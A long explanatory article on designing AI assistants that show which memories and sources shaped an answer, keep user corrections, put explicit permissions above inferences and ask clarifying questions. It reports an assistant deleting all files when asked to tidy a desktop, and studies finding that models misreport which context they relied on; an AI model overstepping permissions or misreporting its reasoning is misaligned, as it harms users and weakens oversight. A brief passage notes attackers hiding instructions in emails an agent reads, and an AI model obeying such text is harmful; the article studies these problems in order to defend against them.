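# Designing AI assistants that show their context, accept correction, follow explicit permissions and ask when unsure

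## The four patterns and the terms they rest on

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product built on a language model that answers requests and may act for its user. Early assistants mostly wrote text, but current ones can also search a user's email, keep notes about her between conversations, and send, move or delete things for her. As a result, the user does not see most of what lies behind a response, and the assistant has no access to most of what the user has in mind. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), concedes that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely has full information about the user's situation or intent.

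Four design patterns address the problem. The assistant shows the user the information behind an answer, lets her correct it, puts her explicit permissions ahead of its own inferences, and asks a question when a wrong guess would cause serious problems. All four depend on how an assistant produces a response.

### What the model receives and what the user sees

A model's context is everything it receives when it produces a response. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into the model when it generates output. When a user types "clean up my inbox before my trip", those seven words are a small part of the context. The model may first receive instructions from the company that trained it and the company that built the product, a list of available tools, stored facts about the user, and the earlier messages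 of the conversation. After the user's message, it receives whatever the tools return, such as senders, subject lines and the text of emails.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sorts the messages in a conversation by their source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the maker of the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from other programs. Users typically see their own messages, the model's replies and sometimes the messages to and from tools. They may not know that the system and developer messages exist. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software drops part of the history, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know this. She may still rely on something she said earlier that the model no longer has.

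Memory is information about a user that a product keeps from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT and Gemini both offer it. Memory affects an answer only after software puts it into the context. In a simple version that Anthropic describes, the model writes notes to storage outside the context window (the limited amount of text it can take in at once) and retrieves them later. A list of everything a product has stored about a user therefore doesn't show which items shaped a particular answer.

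Connected apps make the selection harder. Google's Personal Intelligence lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Google Photos and other accounts if she links them. Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens, but a person's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude, according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026). So the system searches for pieces that look relevant and puts those into the context. It can choose the wrong pieces or misread what it finds. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user buys heavy metal concert tickets for a brother, and the model takes the receipt as evidence of the user's own taste. The user sees an odd recommendation but not the mistake that caused it.

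In long tasks, some products add another hidden step. As the context window fills up, they have the model summarise the conversation so far and continue from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. Overly aggressive compaction can lose details that turn out to matter later. For example, a summary might drop the remark "Leave anything from my landlord alone".

To do more than write text, a model makes a tool call, which is a request for outside software to perform one action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI gives both as examples of calls whose effects can be difficult or impossible to reverse. According to OpenAI, the model writes a message addressed to a tool, a program runs the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. Other software can check each request before the program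 runs it.

An agent is an assistant that uses tools to carry out several steps by itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In the company's example of an expense claim, the agent reads photographs of receipts, sorts the charges and submits them. The expense system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Each pass through the loop adds material to the context that the user has never read, and a misreading at the first step can carry through all the later ones.

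### What each pattern is for

Hidden context is the most basic failure. An answer may rest on an outdated note or a gift receipt, and the user cannot find out. The remedy is to show her which memories, files, emails and instructions the assistant used and their provenance, the record of where each piece came from.

A false memory also keeps producing wrong answers until someone changes it, and telling the assistant once may not be enough. Venkatachary lists overlooked corrections among Gemini's known problems. For example, a user says she doesn't usually eat steak, and a week later the model suggests a steakhouse. A product that accepts correction lets users easily correct what the assistant has wrong, and applies the correction to later answers as well as the current one.

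Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted. In OpenAI's example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The assistant can guard against this by separating explicit permission, which the user has stated in words or in a setting, from inferred permission, which the assistant concludes the user would give. Explicit permission takes precedence when the two conflict. An agent's scope of autonomy is the set of agreed limits on what it may do, spend and access. OpenAI added this idea to its Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

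Another problem is silent guessing, in which a model picks one reading of an underspecified request and carries on without telling the user. Many requests are underspecified, meaning that even with the available context, they leave open which of several results the user wants. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) cites tests by Laban and colleagues in which language models did worse over several turns of conversation than in a single turn. The models often committed to assumptions early and then failed to recover. Newer models may do better, but users will still find it hard to catch an assumption that the model doesn't state. The assistant can instead ask a clarifying question when a wrong guess would be worse for the user than the interruption.

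An agent should not ask about every gap in what it knows, because stopping at every uncertainty would remove most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up from matters of preference or intent that only the user can settle.

### The inbox request

In the inbox case, the assistant has a stored note that the user likes newsletters archived. She has allowed it to read and archive mail, but nobody has mentioned deleting. The mail service may well offer a delete function through the same connection, but being able to delete mail doesn't give the assistant permission to do so.

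Each pattern applies at a different point. The assistant tells her that it plans to archive newsletters because of a preference saved in a note she can open. She replies that travel newsletters should stay, and the assistant changes the note so the exception will still apply before her next trip. She gave it permission to archive, so it archives the rest but deletes nothing, even though someone who wants a clean inbox may well want the junk gone. "Clean up" also doesn't specify what to do with old unanswered messages from people. Archiving those could make her miss something while she is away, so the assistant asks her what to do.

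An assistant with none of the four patterns might produce an inbox that looks just as tidy. The user would notice the difference at the airport, when searching for a hotel confirmation that the model had mistaken for an advertisement.

The patterns depend on one another, which affects the order in which a team should build them. Users need to see the assistant's context before they can correct it. The product also has to keep their answers to the assistant's questions, or a user would have to explain what to do with unanswered messages before every trip. To rank explicit permission above inference, the product must record where each item in its memory came from. For example, "fine to delete newsletters" is permission to act if the user said it, but a guess if the model inferred it after she deleted three newsletters. If the product stores both in the same form, nobody can tell which one it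 is.

One pattern can also reduce the reliance on another. If the assistant shows which messages it archived and lets the user restore them with one click, a wrong guess does little harm, so the assistant can ask less often. It has more reason to ask before deleting a message, which may be irreversible. A team that builds only the questions, without displaying context or keeping a lasting record of the answers, will probably end up with an assistant that asks too often.

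### Where the patterns come from

These ideas are older than today's language models. In 1999 Eric Horvitz published principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which the user and the software can each take the lead. They included a way to decide whether software should act on a guess or wait for the user, by comparing the expected benefits and drawbacks. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed two decades of such advice into 18 guidelines, eight of which match principles Horvitz had published.

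The group, mostly at Microsoft, began with 168 candidate guidelines from industry practice, public articles and research papers. Three members sorted these into 35 concepts. The team then removed concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too narrow, or not specific to AI, which left 20. Eleven members spent an hour looking for cases where 13 products or features followed or broke these 20. The team then merged some guidelines, split others and dropped a few that rarely appeared in interfaces, to reach 18.

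Next, 49 interface designers and researchers tested the list on 20 popular products, from music recommenders to voice assistants. They reported 313 cases in which a product applied a guideline and 277 in which it violated one. The team reworded nine guidelines that had caused confusion, and a panel of 11 other experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

Six of the 18 come close to the four patterns. The products included two email services that sort messages by importance, and the testers' complaints about them would apply to the inbox assistant with little change.

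| Pattern | Failure it addresses | Closest guidelines of 2019 | What testers reported about email sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the context | Hidden context | 11: make clear why the system did what it did | No way to find out why a message counted as unimportant |
| Accept correction | Errors that persist | 9: support efficient correction; 15: encourage granular feedback; 16: convey the consequences of user actions | Users can mark a message as important, but the effect on later sorting is unclear |
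| Follow explicit permission | Overreach | 17: provide global controls | The only choice is on or off, for all messages |
| Ask when unsure | Silent guessing | 10: scope services when in doubt | No sign of doubt, and no request for the user's help |

Guideline 11 was among the most violated, and testers seldom judged it irrelevant to a product. They wanted explanations but could not get them. The study shows that practitioners can recognise the guidelines in real products and can mostly tell them apart. It did not measure whether people do better with products that follow the guidelines.

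The 2019 list is weakest on permission. Guideline 17 recommends settings, but none of the 18 guidelines ranks a stated permission above an inference. This is unsurprising because the features tested mostly recommended, filtered or predicted things, and the closest any came to acting for the user was setting a reminder. The list also gives little guidance on when to ask. A good clarifying question depends on weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties, but Amershi and colleagues deliberately left out Horvitz's principle of doing so because it calls for decisions inside the model, and they wanted guidelines that an evaluator could check from the interface.

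Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, argue that both Horvitz's principles and the 2019 guidelines suit bounded tasks such as search and recommendation, but do not fully cover agents that share control with a user over a long task and keep memory across sessions. From 106 research papers they derived 14 principles, which include letting users override an agent at any point, making its intentions visible, and storing the user's goals and values as well as past actions. Many of those papers studied older, scripted agents. Zhu and colleagues reply that such principles reflect the relationship between person and agent, whatever the underlying technology. This is plausible, but their review could not test it.

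They also had three evaluators rate nine current products against the principles, on a scale from −2 to +2. The products scored highest on conduct during an interaction and lowest on conduct over time, averaging −0.50 on the principle about storing goals and values and −1.22 on the one about preventing unhealthy dependency. With only three evaluators, these scores are a rough measure, but the low score for memory concerns the component that has to store a user's corrections and her answers to questions.

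## Showing users which context shaped an answer

An assistant can show its context at two levels. An account-level view lists what the product remembers about a user, and an answer-level view lists what went into a particular answer. ChatGPT offers both. Gemini mostly relies on the model to mention what it used.

### What ChatGPT and Gemini show

ChatGPT shows what it remembers across a user's account in the memory summary, a page of text about the user's work, hobbies, travel and so on. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduced the current system, a background process draws on many conversations to write and update ChatGPT's memories, and the summary presents the highlights. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. So even if a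 user finds no mistakes in the summary, ChatGPT may still remember something false about her.

ChatGPT users probably didn't ask for most of their saved memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, using histories donated by 80 people. The entries belonged to 65 of those people, an average of about 32 each. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT created the rest on its own. Of all the entries, 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said.

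The answer-level view, called Sources, may appear below a response that uses personal context. It can list past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced it in May and warned that it may not show every factor behind an answer. It may, for example, list some of the most relevant past chats instead of all those ChatGPT searched and referenced. OpenAI had promised more in January. Its release notes, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*, stated that any past chat used to answer a question would appear as a source.

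Google makes a looser commitment. Woodward (2026) writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected apps, and that users can ask if it doesn't. They can also regenerate an answer without personalisation and compare the two versions. This gives them a rough idea of whether their data affected the answer, but doesn't show which piece of data did.

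An account-level view can lag behind the conversation. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that Claude extracts memories at the end of a session. A list of its memories may therefore not yet include something the user said ten minutes ago. A larger drawback is that few people will read 32 entries to check whether one is out of date. An answer-level view shows the outdated entry when it affects an answer.

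### Which mistakes a user can catch

Venkatachary's list of Gemini's known errors, which Google published in January 2026, suggests that a view of the context behind an answer has to reveal what Google calls tunnel vision, where one interest takes over unrelated answers. A user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them. Another, who has a marathon coming up, asks what socks to buy and sees only running socks. Showing the sources for each answer makes this error easy to spot, because the same memory keeps appearing under answers where it doesn't belong.

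Other errors occur when an assistant draws the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence, so a useful display puts the inference next to the evidence. Woodward gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini may conclude that he loves golf, when he only goes because of his son. A display that reads "Google Photos" tells him very little, but "You enjoy golf, based on photos taken at a golf course" shows him both the mistake and its cause. Similarly, if a user buys a book and returns it the next day, the order confirmation is genuine, but the conclusion that she kept the book is wrong.

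Missed life changes are harder to show. Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. A display can list the old anniversary, which the user will recognise as outdated, but not the separation, because the system has no record of it. Failed searches cause a similar problem. When a user asks for a summary of last month's activities, Gemini may have information on only a fraction of them, and a list of what it found doesn't show what it missed. It would help to say where the software looked, for example "Searched Gmail and Photos, but not your calendar".

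Sometimes the answer itself can show which context shaped it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has returned from a trip asks for takeaway places that are still open. ChatGPT begins by giving the time in Singapore, so she can see from the first line that it is using her old location. With an up-to-date memory, ChatGPT opens by naming the neighbourhood it will search from. An opening sentence like this is probably the easiest answer-level view to build.

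### Keeping the record from retrieval to display

To give users a fuller view of the context behind an answer, a team has to record where each item came from when the software retrieves it. The record should include the text that the model received, a link to the original, the date, and whether the user stated the fact or the model inferred it. Memories can change, so someone who looks back at an old answer needs the saved text to see the version that shaped it. For example, after a trip, ChatGPT's memory system can rewrite "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

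The software must then carry the record through to the response. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* describes the model's input as the system prompt, the memories and the user's query joined end to end. After joining them, the software needs an index of which text came from which item. If the model later summarises a long conversation, the summary has to keep the labels of the items it draws on, or later answers that use the summary can't be traced back to those items.

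Web searches can also make it harder to see which context shaped an answer. ChatGPT may use a remembered diet or location to write a better search query, and the results will reflect that memory even if the answer doesn't mention it. The software should attach the memory to both the search and the response.

For most answers, the display needs only a few entries, each with a conclusion, its source and a link. It should indicate what it leaves out. "Showing 3 of 11 items found" is more useful than a general warning that the list may be incomplete. The display should also list any kinds of context it never shows, such as the developer's instructions.

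### What the model retrieved, reports and relies on

Even a perfect record of retrieval doesn't show what the model did with each item. A display can list the items the software retrieved, the items the model reports using, or the items that changed the answer, and these lists can differ a great deal. A user can't tell from the label "Sources" which one she is looking at. OpenAI's help page describes the listed items as having contributed to personalisation, but doesn't explain how ChatGPT determines this.

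Models are poor at reporting which context they relied on, although asking them is the easiest way to get a shorter list than the retrieval log. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer. Each model had to finish with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none". The researchers then removed the suggestion and collected four more answers. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer at most once in the four tries without it, and as non-influential if it did so three or four times. They excluded cases with two matches.

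Nine of the 11 models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so in 71% and 55% of cases. When a suggestion had made no difference, however, they still credited it in 65% and 23% of cases. Zhou and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions. The 11 models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where random answers would score 0.50.

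These were mostly trivia questions, and models may be better or worse at reporting their use of personal memories. But *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) found a similar pattern when models that take both images and text predicted how their answers would change if the available inputs changed. In a check with two models and four alternative wordings of the prompt, the answers changed more than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and less than predicted in four.

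Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the models' own responses, changing only the final line to match the result of the removal test. Scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. A model trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users read. Training on users' suggestions alone made reports about other kinds of information worse, so a team that wants honest reports about memories should probably include memories in the training data.

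### Removing an item to see what changes

Instead of asking the model what shaped its answer, software can use attribution by ablation, which removes an item from the context and measures how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind for language models. It distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to make it. No photo supports the claim that the parent at the golf course loves golf, but the photos caused the model to make that claim, so he needs to see them.

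The simplest version is called leave-one-out. The score for item *i*, as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) writes it in slightly different notation, is

score(*i*) = log p(answer | all items) − log p(answer | all items except *i*)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it originally gave. A positive score means that the item made the answer more likely. The model doesn't have to write anything new, only to score the old answer again. For *m* items this takes *m* + 1 runs, as *Jevidence* (2026) notes, one with everything in place and one for each removal.

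Suppose a user asks for somewhere nice to have dinner in Leeds on Friday, and the assistant suggests a candlelit restaurant called Marlowe's. The software had retrieved four memories, and with all four in the context, the model gives the name "Marlowe's" a probability of 0.20. This example uses invented numbers and natural logarithms.

| Memory removed | Probability of "Marlowe's" without it | How many times likelier the memory made it | Leave-one-out score |
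|---|---|---|---|
| Her wedding anniversary is on Friday | 0.01 | 20 | 3.00 |
| She is vegetarian | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| She likes coffee shops | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| She is training for a marathon | 0.22 | 0.91 | −0.10 |

The team now needs a cut-off. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability by a factor of at least two. By that rule, the anniversary and the diet shaped the suggestion. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* divides each positive score by the sum of the positive scores and keeps the items with at least an equal share, which is 25% when there are four. The anniversary gets 72% and the diet 22%, so this rule would hide the diet, a memory that made the suggestion two and a half times as likely, because another memory mattered more. The fixed factor is safer for a display meant to expose mistakes.

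Precision and recall measure how good a display is. Precision is the share of displayed items that shaped the answer, and recall is the share of influential items that the display includes. A panel that lists everything retrieved shows four items, of which two mattered, so its precision is 2/4, or 50%, and its recall is 2/2, or 100%. If the assistant instead writes, "I picked somewhere with a good vegetarian menu," it names one of the two items that mattered and nothing else, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%.

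If the user separated from her husband in the spring, she needed to see the anniversary among the items that shaped the answer. An average over many answers can hide a failure to show it. A team can test for this directly by planting an outdated memory in test accounts and counting how often the display includes that memory when it changes the answer.

### Where removal gives the wrong result

Leave-one-out can miss a fact that appears twice. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from, so the anniversary might reach the model both as a memory and as part of an old conversation. If the software removes either copy, the model still makes the suggestion because it has the other, so both copies score close to zero.

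ContextCite handles duplicates better because it removes a random subset of about half the items in each run. It records the probability of the original answer each time, then fits a linear model that gives every item a weight. Two copies of a fact are both removed in about a quarter of the runs, so each should receive roughly half of their joint effect. The fitting method also pushes most weights to zero, which is appropriate because a few sources often explain a statement. In one example, 32 runs were enough to attribute an answer to sentences in a 98-sentence context. A team with good provenance records can instead remove all copies of a fact at once.

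The software also has to repeat any step that the removed item influenced. If it deletes "She is vegetarian" but keeps the search results that this memory produced, the model's input will still include a page of vegetarian restaurants, and the score for the memory's influence will be too low.

Agents can use the same test on their actions. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) removes one earlier step at a time and measures the drop in the average log-probability of the action's tokens. This might show that the inbox assistant archived a message because of a saved note, or because of something in another email. The second case can be a security problem, since an attacker may hide instructions in an email. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions in a model's context, ContextCite ranked the instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

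Testing four memories takes only five runs, but a long prompt with thousands of separate pieces would take thousands, and several recent methods try to reduce that number. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the number of runs depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt. For an error of about ε, it needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε runs, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the effects of interactions between pieces of context to shrink quickly as more pieces are involved. They found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model.

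Reading the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on the others, takes even less computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention worked almost as well as ContextCite on one model and poorly on another. *Jevidence* trains a predictor to estimate leave-one-out scores from attention. An earlier attention method tested in the same paper ranked a correct item first in only 28% to 43% of cases on four models.

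A model can also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document it did not use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured this in *Cited but Unused*. They took answers containing a fact such as a date, replaced that fact with a false one in all the retrieved passages, and asked again. A model that repeated the original fact must have relied on its training. This happened in 1.2% of cases for the smallest of six open models and 15.7% for the worst. When a false date was only two to five years off, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% in one model and from 13.3% to 8.5% in another.

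Four of the six models regularly used citations, and those four attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from training. A standard check of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance at detecting these cases. Leave-one-out scored only slightly better, between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Personal facts should be less affected by this problem, because a model is very unlikely to have learned from training that a particular user is vegetarian. But the model might recommend a well-known restaurant that it would have suggested to anyone, then add that it suits the user's diet. The removal test can detect this, because removing the memory would barely change the probability that the model recommends that restaurant.

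### Whether explanations help users

Researchers studied similar displays long before language models. In 2009 Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami ran a controlled study of context-aware systems, which act on information that users don't type in, such as their location. They showed more than 200 participants examples of a system's decisions with different automatically generated explanations, and tested how well they understood the system. Explaining why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust. Explaining why it had not done something else led to lower understanding, although participants still performed adequately.

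This favours a display that leads with the reasons for the answer and explains why the assistant didn't give a different one only when the user asks. If a user asks why the assistant didn't suggest her usual steakhouse, the software can repeat the removal test, scoring the steakhouse instead of Marlowe's, and look for the memory whose removal makes the steakhouse most likely.

Showing users the evidence behind an answer doesn't necessarily change how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for asking questions about research papers, which links the claims in an answer to evidence. The 26 participants used both this interface and a plainer one. They trusted the language model less with PaperTrail, a medium-sized effect, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The paper suggests that learning the interface may have distracted participants from their writing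 task, or that they trusted the interface more while trusting the model less. The study is small and did not involve personal memory, but a team shouldn't assume that users who trust an answer less will also check it more.

Studies of AI memory often measure how clear the system seems to users. In *What should AI forget?* (2026), participants do the same task under two conditions. They rate on five-point scales whether the memory state was always clear and whether they could understand why the system had saved something, and they also report how much mental effort they spent managing the memory. These questions are useful, but people can feel that they understand a system when they don't. Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested understanding directly. A team could do the same by asking users which memory led to a suggestion and comparing their answers with the results of the removal test.

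### Clutter, bystanders and unearned trust

A list of everything retrieved can become too long to read, especially when the assistant searches years of email. Sorting the items by their measured influence on the answer helps, because usually only a few matter. The display can start as a single line, such as "Used 2 memories and 1 email", and expand when the user wants more. It should show more detail when an answer could lead to a booking or a purchase.

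The same details can reveal private information about the user to anyone who sees her screen. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of the memories they studied contained personal data as European law defines it, and that 35% of participants had health information in their memories. A Sources panel under an answer about lunch could reveal a diagnosis to a colleague. OpenAI leaves Sources out when a user shares a conversation through a link. This protects her privacy from the recipient, but not from someone looking at her screen, and it also prevents the recipient from seeing what shaped the answer.

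One way to protect private information is to hide the context until the user opens it. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes a memory system that can explain why it kept, summarised or dropped an item without revealing the raw text. A view of the context behind an answer could similarly label each item without showing its text, but "Health" may already reveal too much, while "1 email" is too little for the user to notice a mistake. The details should be one tap away, but hiding them won't help if the answer itself mentions a diagnosis.

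Displays can also make users trust an assistant more than they should. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which even unfaithful explanations made people trust AI more. In the restaurant example, "I picked somewhere with a good vegetarian menu" is true and sounds considerate, but it omits the memory that mattered most. Designers can reduce this risk by writing labels that state only what the software has established. A retrieval log supports "Found while preparing this answer", but "This changed the answer" should appear only if someone has run the removal test.

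## Accepting a correction and making it last

Suppose a user sees her old wedding anniversary among the sources for a restaurant suggestion and wants it removed. She could tell the assistant in the chat, edit the memory, delete the conversation it came from, or press the thumbs-down button. Some of these actions affect only the next few answers, while others affect every later conversation.

### What each kind of correction changes

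The table starts with the corrections that have the narrowest reach.

| Correction | What it changes | How long it lasts | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or undoing a task | Actions the agent has taken or was about to take | The current task | Stored memories, and actions that nobody can reverse |
| A message in the chat | Later answers in that conversation | Until the conversation ends or the message drops out of the context | Stored memories, unless the product also saves the correction |
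| Marking a source "not relevant" | How the assistant uses that source | OpenAI doesn't specify | The source itself |
| Editing a stored memory | Answers in any conversation that uses the memory | Until the user or a later update changes it | The chat or email behind the memory |
| Deleting a source | Anything that would have drawn on that source | Permanently | Copies and conclusions stored elsewhere |
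| A standing instruction | Answers in all conversations | Until the user removes it | The facts it tells the model to ignore |
| A rating | Possibly later models, for all users | As long as those models are in use | The current answer and the user's memories |

Rating an answer may not help the user who rates it. Woodward asks Gemini users to give over-personalised answers a thumbs-down, but he suggests telling Gemini directly when it has a fact wrong ("I don't like golf"). Developers also have good reason to set some feedback aside. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) separates factual errors, which matter to anyone who asks the same question, from complaints such as "Make it shorter", which might make the answer worse for other people if developers acted on them.

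Most people correct an assistant by sending a follow-up message. In *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), which tested an editable conversation history, 94.1% of participants said they usually do this, and only 35.3% edited earlier messages. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that users' feedback often lacked detail and rarely went beyond the task at hand. Corrections made this way are therefore short-lived unless the software recognises and saves them. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of harmful chatbot answers, every model accepted every correction within the same session, but without memory, none of those corrections could affect a new session.

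Explanations can help people make better corrections. In 2015 Todd Kulesza and colleagues tested explanatory debugging with a program that sorted messages by topic. It showed users which words had led to each decision and let them change how much a word counted. Participants understood this program 52% better than others understood a conventional version, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as quickly. But the program was simple enough to explain completely, and users could adjust the numbers that produced its decisions. Editing an assistant's memory changes the model's input, but the user can't directly control how much weight the model gives it.

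### Suppressing and deleting in ChatGPT

ChatGPT offers most of these controls. A user can type a correction into the memory summary, or highlight a passage and correct it. The Sources panel under an answer may also let her edit a saved memory, delete a past chat, or mark a source as not relevant.

"Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often, but doesn't delete the chat, file or email it came from. It suits a fact that is true but painful, such as a bereavement, but is a poor way to fix a mistake because the mistake is still in the source.

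Deletion is more complicated because chats and saved memories are separate. A memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and the chat still mentions the fact if she deletes only the memory. To remove her anniversary completely, she has to delete the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, then check for it in the memory summary, her other chats (including archived ones), her files and her connected apps. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading it in future, but doesn't remove past conversations that used her emails. Deletions may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

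Turning memory off doesn't delete the chats either. If the user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats she kept, possibly including one about the anniversary.

### How a deleted fact comes back

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) demonstrates this problem in three products. A user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and ChatGPT brought it up in the next interaction. Copilot said it would not retain a fact the user had removed from its saved memories, then referred to it anyway because the chat history still contained it. A Gemini user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but later replies still revealed where she lived. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

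Ohrimenko's solution is to track which messages the model had in its context when it wrote each reply. The set of messages to delete along with message *m* is

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m*′) for every reply *m*′ whose context included *m*

In an ordinary chat, the model receives the whole history each time, so this would delete every reply after *m*. Ohrimenko's system gives the model only the most relevant past messages so that fewer replies depend on each one.

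This removes what the model derived from a fact, but the fact can also return from evidence that never depended on it. For example, if a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a dinner booking names the owner's spouse, a model could connect the spouse to the contract. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in long simulated conversations. They stated each secret directly and also spread it across several ordinary messages that revealed it only in combination. After they deleted the statement and everything derived from it, a model given the remaining evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and model.

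The assistants seemed to have forgotten much more than this, because their own searches often missed the evidence. In one simple system, the share of secrets the assistant could recall through its own search fell from 91–95% to 57–60% after the deletion. Zhang and colleagues also had a model choose ten more messages to delete from 20 search results. Afterward, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable, although deleting five well-chosen messages would have been enough to make any one of them unrecoverable. The researchers had planted enough evidence to make recovery possible, so a real user's secrets may be harder to recover.

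Another approach is to save the request to forget. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system that retires the matching facts and keeps the request as a rule never to rely on them. This can stop the model from using a fact even if it infers that fact again, but the rule itself records what the user wanted gone. That is fine for an old anniversary but may be unacceptable for a diagnosis. A product could offer both "Stop using this" and "Erase this", and explain the difference.

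### Storing a correction

Overwriting the old fact is the simplest way to store a correction, but it discards history that can still be useful and that a user may need if she wants to undo the correction. *Reglos* keeps dated versions. When a user changes her mind, the system marks the old fact as no longer valid, adds the new one, and stores when each was true and when it was recorded. Frequent rewriting can also hurt performance. *AtomMem* (2026) compared a system that rewrote a fact only when new information contradicted it with one that rewrote it whenever new information changed or extended it. The first made 301 edits to the second's 959 and scored better on every measure.

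Old versions should usually stay out of the model's context. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that models often answer with an old value even when the new one is also in their context. Of the 333 errors that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, made on a simple updating task, 331 were old values. Moving a mention of an old preference closer to the question raised the share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the text clearly marked that preference as out of date. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in that test, but stronger models failed on long histories. After 2,048 operations in warehouse and software logs, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when they received only the final state. So the software should work out the final state itself and give the model, for example,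 "Lives in Portland" without adding "No longer lives in Seattle".

A correction also has to reach the conclusions the assistant drew from the old fact. If a user who was vegetarian starts eating fish, a separate note that she avoids seafood restaurants is now wrong too. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), answers were 90.7% accurate when the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, and 99.6% when they also removed the conclusion. A team can find these conclusions if each memory lists the items it came from.

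The assistant then has to decide how widely to apply the correction. "No steak tonight" should expire by morning, but "I've stopped eating beef" should last. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) has a model look for phrases such as "but now" or "no longer like", which suggest a changed preference. It treats "I like X when tired" as a new preference with a condition. *TellOnce* (2026) gives its simulated users preferences with conditions and exceptions, and keeps these separate from the details of a single task. A stored correction needs fields for conditions and exceptions, and an end date where one applies.

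When the user's wording doesn't make clear how broadly a correction applies, a narrow reading is usually safer, though not for allergies. She'll notice if the assistant suggests a second steakhouse and can correct it again, but she probably won't notice the restaurants that an overly broad rule hides from her.

The software also needs a rule for conflicting records. A sensible rule is that the user's explicit correction overrides anything the assistant inferred, even later, and that her latest explicit statement overrides earlier ones. Retrieving both records and letting the model choose is risky. In a set of difficult tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text included the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

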